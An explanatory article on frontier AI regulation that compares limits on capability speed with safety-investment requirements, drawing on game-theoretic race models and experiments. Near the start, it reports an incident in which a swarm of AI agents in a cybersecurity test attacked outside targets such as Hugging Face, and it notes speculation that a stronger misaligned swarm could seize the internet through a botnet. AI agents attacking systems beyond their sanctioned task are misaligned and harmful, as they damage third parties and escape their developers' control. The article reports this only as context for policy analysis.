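# Regulating frontier AI: limits on the speed of capability development versus requirements for safety investment

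## Speed, effort and risk as targets of regulation

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws aimed at frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It aims to make severe harm less likely, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks nobody asked for. A government can limit how fast these companies make their models more capable, or it can leave the pace alone and require them to put more work into safety.

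In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough by itself, and that capability gains had to slow so that prevention could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI models had begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm just as misaligned (as far from what its developers intended) but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is speculative, though he adds that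 milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from an open letter of that name, which employees of frontier developers published on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by early August. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter greatly understated the danger and that "security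 measures" would be useless against machines that improve themselves.

Some lawmakers who wrote effort requirements into law now also favor pacing. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier safety wrote that coordinated pacing is likely the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

### Where a rule can act

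Building a frontier model requires compute, meaning chips and the calculations developers run on them. A government can limit how many chips a company may buy or operate. It can also set a compute floor, a minimum share of the company's compute that must go to a named use such as safety research.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, using data from close to the whole internet. In post-training, the developer reshapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding good answers. Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips carry out. Bills use FLOP thresholds for different purposes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers had to file a safety plan, while other bills would forbid training above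 a threshold.

Training compute is also becoming a worse measure of a model's capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that pretraining once took about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, observers estimated that post-training took 10 to 20%, and models could also do better by computing for longer when answering a question. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below California's compute threshold. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer rules triggered by a company's total spending on AI research.

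Developers use a new model internally before they release it, including for research on the next model. According to OpenAI, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so a law covering only releases would not have applied to it. A rule can require tests before internal use spreads. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that OpenAI, where he is chief global affairs officer, set such a requirement for its model Astra. Amodei's principles of November 2026 would also restrict internal use, by imposing a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

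Most people expect regulation to apply at release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, and set the terms of release according to the findings, from unrestricted release to no release. Developers would repeat the assessment whenever someone discovered a new capability after release. The paper also proposed rules for every earlier stage, because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and models can spread quickly once released.

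### Three kinds of rule

A **speed rule** limits how fast or how far capability may advance. An example would be a law that forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP before 2029.

An **effort rule** requires a developer to do safety work or devote resources to it, without directly limiting capability. For example, it might require the developer to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and to publish the results. The developer can advance capabilities as fast as it likes if it complies.

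A **conditional rule** lets development or release continue only if the developer meets stated safety conditions. For example, if a test shows that a half-trained model can break into well-defended networks, the developer must stop training until it can show that its safeguards work. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this type, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

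How much a conditional rule slows developers depends on its conditions. If every developer already meets them, the rule slows nobody. At the other extreme, the signatories of a 2025 statement reprinted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* want a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. That ban might work exactly like a speed rule for many years.

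The labels do not always match what people propose. Anderljung and colleagues list "avoiding large jumps in capabilities between model generations" among possible safety standards, although it is a limit on speed. Amodei says that pacing means developers should take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have, but training need not halt. This is closer to a conditional rule than to a speed limit. His plan also includes limits on the rate of unchecked progress, but as a later step, which companies in democratic countries would agree on with government support. Lehane takes a conditional position for OpenAI, saying that if a company cannot meet a safety bar without slowing capability growth, the bar should come first.

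### Why a developer left alone goes too fast

A developer gains much from being first and bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. This affects both how fast it moves and how much it spends on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model a month early earns the developer $1 billion and adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose no more than it is worth, say $500 billion, so its share of the expected harm is $0.5 billion and the early release looks profitable. If $1 billion of extra safety work would halve the added risk, it would save the world an expected $5 billion but the developer only $0.25 billion, so the developer would not do the work.

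Rivalry adds to this. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful competitors. An Axios headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

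Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this picture may be too gloomy. He imagines two countries, with a 50% risk of extinction if the first builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the first country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 60, a shared one at 80 and extinction at 0 (these values are invented, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's). If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 50 to the first country and holding back is worth 24. If the rival waits, rushing is still worth 50, but waiting is worth 72. Each side's best move is therefore to do what the other does. That makes agreement easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. The result depends on both sides believing in the risk, and Carlsmith concedes that a country that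 thinks extinction is a fantasy will rush regardless.

### What each rule leaves uncertain

A government that steps in has to choose which variable to fix. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, is the classic analysis of such a choice for ordinary goods. In it, a regulator wants an amount *q* of something useful, such as clean air, which costs C(*q*) to produce and brings benefits B(*q*). The regulator can order that amount, or set a price and let producers decide how much to supply. The two methods give the same result if the regulator has perfect knowledge, but they differ if it is unsure of the costs. An order fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain, whereas a price fixes the cost of the last unit, but producers may supply more or less than the regulator wanted.

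Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. It would be cheaper to offer a price per flight and let the airlines with the lowest costs come forward, but too few planes would mean disaster, so the sensible planner orders the number. For small uncertainties he derives the advantage of a price over an order:

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2 C″²)

Here σ² measures how wrong the regulator may be about marginal cost, C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises, and B″, a negative number, is how steeply marginal benefit falls. An order is better when marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises, as it does with the flights.

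Rules for AI developers are seldom prices in Weitzman's sense, but the same reasoning applies. Each rule fixes one variable, so another has to change when conditions differ from what was expected. In a crude model, the risk left in a new system, in percent, equals the difficulty of making it safe divided by the months of safety work before release. The difficulty is either 2 or 12, and nobody knows which.

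- A speed rule that imposes six months between models fixes the date. The risk comes out at 0.33% or at 2%, provided the developer spends those months on safety, which a pure speed rule does not require.
- A risk ceiling, a legal maximum on the chance of catastrophe, fixes the risk. With a ceiling of 1% the wait is two months or twelve.
- An effort rule that sets the size of the safety team fixes neither. A developer in a hurry might release after three months, at a risk of 0.67% or 4%.

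Under Weitzman's condition, a ceiling on risk is not obviously the best choice, even though risk is what everyone cares about. Expected harm rises in a straight line with the probability of catastrophe, so going from 1% to 2% adds as much as going from 2% to 3%. When benefits rise in a straight line, his formula favours a price, which here would be a charge on each unit of risk. Capability may be different. If there is a level beyond which a developer can no longer control its models, harm rises sharply at that point and a fixed limit makes more sense. A footnote in Weitzman also counts against a charge. When costs and benefits rise together, producers who face a price cut output just when it is most valuable. The same could happen to safety work, since a model that is unusually hard to make safe is probably also one where safety work matters most.

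The formula cannot settle the matter for AI, where the uncertainty is large. It also assumes that the regulator cannot change its choice for a while. If it could revise a rule at once, the choice of instrument would hardly matter. That assumption fits legislatures fairly well. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

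Effort rules look weakest in this comparison, but compliance with them is easier to observe, a practical advantage that Weitzman also noticed. Nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an inspector can see whether an AI developer ran the required tests, even though no instrument can measure the model's risk.

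### Why the approaches can support each other

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a way to see how the rules fit together. He compares a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, with its safety range, the most powerful system it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, and three abilities help. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, which extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

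Carlsmith imagines explorers in a dark cave partly covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. They have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they can also stand still until the way is clear. In this analogy, an effort rule can improve the lamp, or the flashlight if the effort goes into testing. A speed rule makes the explorers stand still. A conditional rule makes them wait until the flashlight shows a clear path, so it can be no more reliable than the flashlight.

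Pausing AI development achieves little unless the risk falls during the pause. In his later essay on restraint, Carlsmith argues that the case for delay depends on how fast it falls. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He objects to requiring something like formal proof of safety before a pause can end, because the deaths and other risks continue in the meantime.

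The value of a speed rule depends on how much safety work is done while it is in force, and an effort rule is worth more when that work has time to produce results. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the day. He compares it to studying human psychology on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers use it for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. The two kinds of rule can also conflict. A speed limit drawn too broadly would stop the experiments on capable models that safety researchers need, so Carlsmith wants any system of restraint to allow those experiments.

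In practice much depends on what an outsider can see, and that varies a great deal from case to case.

| Case | What the rule fixes | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on speed among competing developers (formal model) | The rate at which capability advances | Each developer's capability over time |
| Minimum level of safety (formal model) | The least safety a developer may provide | The level of safety it actually reaches |
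| Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union | Safety tasks that developers must carry out | Their documents and reports, and whether practice matches them |
| Bills that would stop training above a compute threshold | The largest training run allowed | Chips, and the FLOP that go into each run |
| Development that may continue only under safety conditions | The conditions for taking the next step | Test results, and the developer's argument that the system is safe enough |
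| Minimum shares of compute | The share for safety research or for customers | How a developer divides its compute, and what it counts as safety research |
| Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next | The delay before that use begins | When the model was ready, and what the developer uses it for |
| Monthly limit on catastrophic risk | The chance of catastrophe per month | An estimate of that chance |
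| Checks by an outside party | The evaluator's access | Whether the evaluator sees what employees see |

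## How competing developers respond to a limit on speed

Unlike Carlsmith's two countries, which chose once between rushing and waiting, AI developers choose again every month, watch each other, and can resume racing at any time. Economists' and game theorists' models of such races help predict whether firms would welcome a speed limit, evade it, or slow down without any law. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-maximising firms would voluntarily slow AI research to a safe pace.

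### Earlier models

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. The developers in the model decide only once. According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the incentive to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models the decision as a repeated one, with two teams competing for a large prize over many rounds. Each round, a team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and moves the team forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. If a team wins without ever taking precautions, there is a probability *p* that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

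When the prize is large, the costs of individual rounds hardly matter. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability *p*, so unsafe work is better for the pair as long as *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so if teams copy whoever earns more, unsafe work spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, teams drift into unsafe work even though all of them would do better if everyone worked safely.

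A safe team can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, though this also slows the safe team somewhat. Punishment can restore safety between the two thresholds, but when the risk is below 33%, it suppresses risk-taking that benefits the teams as a group. To punish only between the thresholds, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which is seldom possible with a new technology. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, suggest letting teams choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and punishing only those that sign and then break it. In their simulations, this produced more safety between the thresholds than punishment alone, and teams could still take risks openly when the risk was low.

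The warning about over-regulation depends on this model's assumption that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. That assumption may fit a company that rushes out a faulty product, but an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic would mostly harm other people. If outsiders bear the losses, the range in which unsafe work is good for society shrinks and could disappear.

### When firms race and when they hold back

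In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster hits both competitors. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both face the same hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may grow with the distance between the frontier and the threshold. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the hazard, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

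A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β and both are positive. Progress by one firm thus helps it and hurts its rival, while equal progress by both helps both. Development itself costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms race at full speed forever. In the second, called pacing, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait. The outcome depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

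- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Permanent pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

An invented example shows where the two cutoffs come from. Suppose a year of full-speed work adds 0.6 to the logarithm of a firm's own profit (a rise of 82%) and takes 0.4 from its rival's (a fall of 33%). Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 15% a year. If both firms keep to half speed for two years, each falls one year of full-speed work behind. Each loses only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because its rival has fallen behind too, and avoids two years of hazard, or 0.3, so pacing together is worthwhile. A firm that slows down alone loses the full 0.6 and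 avoids at most 0.3, so it will race if its rival always races. The cutoffs in this example are hazards of 10% and 30% a year, which over two years add up to 0.2 and 0.6.

At 15%, the firms are in the same position as Carlsmith's countries, where each side does best by doing what the other does. At a discount rate of 25% a year, pacing forever is worth 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing forever is worth 5 times. A firm can't get the higher figure by slowing down unless its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh give their own example, in which a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

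This model has no regulator, but it suggests how firms would react to one. Suppose a law capped speed at *g* once the frontier reached the safety threshold. At an intermediate hazard, both firms would earn more under the law and have a reason to support it, since it guarantees the outcome they already prefer. If the hazard were below the lower cutoff, both would earn less and probably resist. The public might still want the law, because Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits from a disaster and leave out the harm to everyone else. At a high hazard, firms can keep to a safe pace on their own, so the law would mainly guard against misjudgment.

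Voluntary restraint is also easiest to establish before capability is far ahead of safety. If the firms in the example are level with each other and more than 0.64 years of full-speed work above the threshold, safety would need over 15 months to catch up. During that time, profits would stop growing and the hazard would continue, so both firms would rather race than wait.

Firms can also cooperate in ways that are unsafe. If they are patient enough, the hazard is moderate, and they can base their choices on the whole history of play, some equilibria in which they take turns at risky development give both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. A regulator should therefore not assume that any arrangement the developers like will keep the frontier below the threshold.

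### Hidden capabilities

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag, *L*, before a new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival, to allow for models that a developer at first uses only internally. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for a period *L* before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

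In the example above, cheating is worth 5 + *L* times current yearly profit, where *L* is the lag in years, and pacing is worth 6.7 times. Pacing can therefore survive a lag of up to 20 months. If the hazard were 12% a year instead of 15%, the longest tolerable lag would be about 8 months, and at 10% it would be zero. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag because the danger alone deters the firms. Racing together is now an equilibrium at every lag and hazard level.

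A rule requiring developers to disclose the capabilities of internal models could therefore slow them down, even though it sets no limit on speed. Fudenberg and Koh mention independent evaluators placed inside companies as one way to shorten the lag. A government enforcing a speed limit would need the same information, because a firm could otherwise break the limit for months before releasing anything. But the government could fine a firm for cheating, whereas rival firms in the model can punish it only by racing, which endangers everyone.

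### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

An effort rule that works would make safety advance faster, which in this model means a higher *g*. Fudenberg and Koh find that this favours pacing. A restrained firm moves at the speed of safety, so it loses less by holding back when safety advances faster. But they find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

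This result assumes that the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold (hazard = κ × distance). When *g* is close to 1, the safe speed is nearly full speed, so racing firms move away from safety very slowly and add little danger, while pacing slows them only slightly. Because the benefit of restraint and the speed it sacrifices shrink together, the firms' choice still depends on how dangerous each step beyond the threshold is. For one set of values in the paper (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3), the formula implies that racing stops being an equilibrium when κ exceeds about 7.5 if *g* is 0.5, about 4.75 if *g* is 0.9, and 4 as *g* approaches 1. If κ is below 4, racing remains an equilibrium however close the safe speed gets to full speed.

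The result changes if the danger jumps as soon as AI crosses the threshold, rather than growing gradually. In the earlier example, where the hazard jumped from zero to 15% a year, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the upper cutoff from 30% to 6%, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Effort rules are still useful when the danger is gradual. After a year of racing, the frontier is 0.1 units above the threshold if *g* is 0.9, compared with 0.5 if *g* is 0.5, so the race is less dangerous. But a government that relies on effort rules alone cannot assume that firms will stop racing once safety research is going well. To be sure of a slower pace, it has to limit the pace or change what firms expect of each other.

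### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Developers benefit from speed for several reasons, which require different remedies. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes impatience, harm to others and the contest for market leadership. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a constant share of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab spends more months at each level of capability but reaches each level with more safety knowledge.

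The central quantity is the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the period. A lab accepts the delay only if this value is at least

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. The middle term arises because each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard it causes. In the last term, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ (not the κ in Fudenberg and Koh's model) measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. In percent per month, the three terms are 0.25 for impatience, 0.5 for harm to others and 7.5 for the contest, or about 8.3 in total. If all labs followed a single rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they would accept any delay worth at least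 0.25 percent per month. The contest would not count, because one of the labs wins the prize in any case.

Gan then removes the causes one at a time. The 37-month length in the second row follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard that it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
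| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Compute doubles every six months in the model, so by the end of the period the last share, 0.06% of the total, is more than all the compute the lab had at the start. The lab can therefore still do research, even though a share that small looks like a ban.

The share of the danger that the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, labs' disregard for most of the hazard. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if done first and 39% if done second, for an average of 65%. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores most of the hazard gives more weight to every private gain from speed. These figures assume a 75% risk, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a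 forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest explains 69% if removed first and 44% on average.

These shares are uncertain because Gan did not measure how much the prize drives real labs. Gan instead assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research and sets κ to the value that makes them choose that fraction. This method attributes to the contest everything that impatience and harm to others cannot explain, which may include the haste of real developers who think the hazard is small.

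The model gives a clearer reason to prefer a common rule to voluntary restraint. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs. A joint pledge would not hold either, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not address speed, so in the model every lab still has the same reason to race.

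Gan also models a rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. Adding the common limit on research would lower it to 4%. The model probably exaggerates the effect on speed, because its labs earn nothing from customers before the race ends and so lose nothing by giving up serving them. In a related calculation that makes safety research more productive instead of raising the safety share, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain in safety.

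This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster safety progress favours restraint. The results differ because a restrained firm in their model can move along the safety threshold without danger, so better safety lets it go faster, whereas every speed in Gan's model carries some danger. At the speed labs choose when racing, better safety research means that an extra month's delay removes less hazard, which weakens the case for waiting.

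In Gan's model, adding competitors makes the race faster. Two labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research, three spend 50%, and four reach the upper limit of 95%. The risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wiola Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a related result. According to Gan's summary, it finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute, so it also adds resources. If each new lab also brings its own full share of danger, the labs may put less of their compute into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. A competition authority that wants more developers could therefore conflict with a safety regulator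 that wants a slower race.

Complete openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule does. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Gan admits that real releases come late, leave out private research and help foreign competitors.

### What the models can show about real firms

Fudenberg and Koh use a game to disprove the common claim that competing firms can never slow down without a government, and they also show that shared danger does not guarantee that firms will. Such a game can test whether these conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not which case applies to today's developers. That depends on the hazard and on how much profits change with a lead, and nobody has measured either. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of the probability of catastrophe between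 5 and 10%, far below the 75% used in the main example.

The models leave out much of what a speed limit would change. Fudenberg and Koh let safety improve at a fixed rate regardless of what firms do, and Gan holds safety research at 5% of compute even when a rule nearly stops capability research. A real developer could cut or expand its safety team. In Gan's model, a delay without safety learning increases the danger because it only adds months of exposure. Both models also represent capability as a single number, but a regulator would have to decide whether an AI system that is better at coding and no better at biology counts as progress.

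### People in a simulated race

Firms are also run by people, who may not weigh danger against profit in the way the equations describe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers act as companies in an online version of the safe-or-unsafe race. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units available in a round. Winners who had played unsafely could lose all their earnings, and this risk grew with their share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum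 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as players with a maximum of 60%. A separate test of how much risk players like to take did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the group with a maximum of 10%. This group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A chart caption reports fewer unsafe choices in this group, while the regression estimates indicate more.

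The paper's title claims more than the data support. The finding about falling behind comes from later, exploratory analysis. In the fullest statistical model, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.34, provided both players had chosen safely in the previous round. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. When the model left out the player's first move, the figure was 1.27 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). The estimate reversed direction if the player's own previous move had been unsafe, and also in simpler models without these distinctions.

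The rival's last move was a better predictor. After an unsafe move by the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest model (p = 0.002) and about 2.3 times as high in a simpler one. This fits the idea that restraint and racing can each sustain themselves, although the study did not establish cause and effect. It fits poorly with the early models of Han and colleagues, in which adding a strategy that copies the rival's last move made no difference.

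One rule of the experiment may explain part of the effect of falling behind. Only winners, including those who tied, could lose their earnings, so a player with little hope of catching up could play unsafely at almost no risk. A real catastrophe would also hurt developers who had fallen behind. The players also differed from the people who run AI companies. They came from an online recruitment platform, 44% of them from South Africa, and risked only a small payment of their own, with no consequences for anyone else.

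Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players. They first reanalysed the human data and obtained almost exactly the same estimates. Over the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, while the seven AI models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The models had no common response to falling behind. The best predictor of the next move was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5 and for humans.

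Language models are a poor substitute for human subjects here. In a separate comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

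## How developers respond to a minimum level of safety

In the race models, each developer makes its product alone, but many AI products are the work of two companies. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model, and another firm adapts it to a particular job, such as screening patients. Either company can make the product safer, but if a law sets a minimum level of safety for only one of them, the other may respond by doing less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that the finished product can then be less safe than it would be without the law.

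### Who moves when, and what each earns

The paper calls the first company the generalist and the second the specialist. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds its model and chooses how safe to make it, or stays out.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still, or stays out.
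5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either stayed out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality, and customers pay *r* for each unit of it. Let δ be the generalist's share of the revenue, *s*₀ the level of safety when the generalist finishes and *s*₁ the final level. The profits are

generalist: δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

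The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ say how expensive safety work is, and the squares make each further unit cost more than the last.

The model assumes that customers pay for safety. This is realistic for faults they would notice, such as bad medical advice, but less realistic for the risk of a pandemic, because most of the victims would never have bought the product.

### How a weak floor backfires

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally. With no floor, each company receives half a unit of money for every unit of safety and stops when more safety would cost it more than that per unit, which happens at 0.25. The generalist contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

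Suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.4, and requires nothing of the generalist. The old arrangement already satisfies this law, but the law can still affect what the developers do because it changes what happens if the generalist does no safety work.

- Without the law, the specialist would still add only 0.25. The generalist would earn 0.125, which is less than 0.1875, so it would not try this.
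- With the law, the specialist has to go to 0.4. That costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so it still makes a small profit of 0.04 and stays in the market. The generalist collects 0.2 for doing nothing.

The generalist therefore stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

A floor can backfire only if it is below the level the companies would reach by themselves and the generalist earns more by leaving the work to the specialist than by doing its part. In the example, both conditions hold for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist. At 0.5 or above, the product cannot end up less safe than it would be without a floor, provided the companies still make it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires in every game of this form in which both companies get a share of the revenue.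 The range of such floors is wider when the generalist's share is larger. By their formulas, it is 0.45 to 0.5 if the generalist gets 20% and about 0.30 to 0.5 if it gets 80%.

These ranges hold the revenue split constant, but the companies negotiate it after they learn of the floor. If they choose the split that maximises their joint profit, they can avoid the problem at a floor of 0.4. With slightly less than 40% of the revenue, the generalist no longer gains by shirking, and safety stays at 0.5. At a floor of 0.49, the example used in the paper's proof, they would have to cut the generalist's share below 4% to prevent shirking, and the specialist would have to do nearly all the work. The companies do better by giving the generalist 351/400 of the revenue, about 88%, and letting safety fall slightly, to 0.49. The specialist's profit then falls to zero.

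The effect also appears in larger versions of the game. In one example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers total safety. When companies can invest in performance as well as safety, a generalist that faces no floor may invest only in performance and leave safety to the specialist.

### Why floors on both companies can help both

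The table compares several laws, again with an equal split. The first and last rows come from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Floor | Generalist's safety work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
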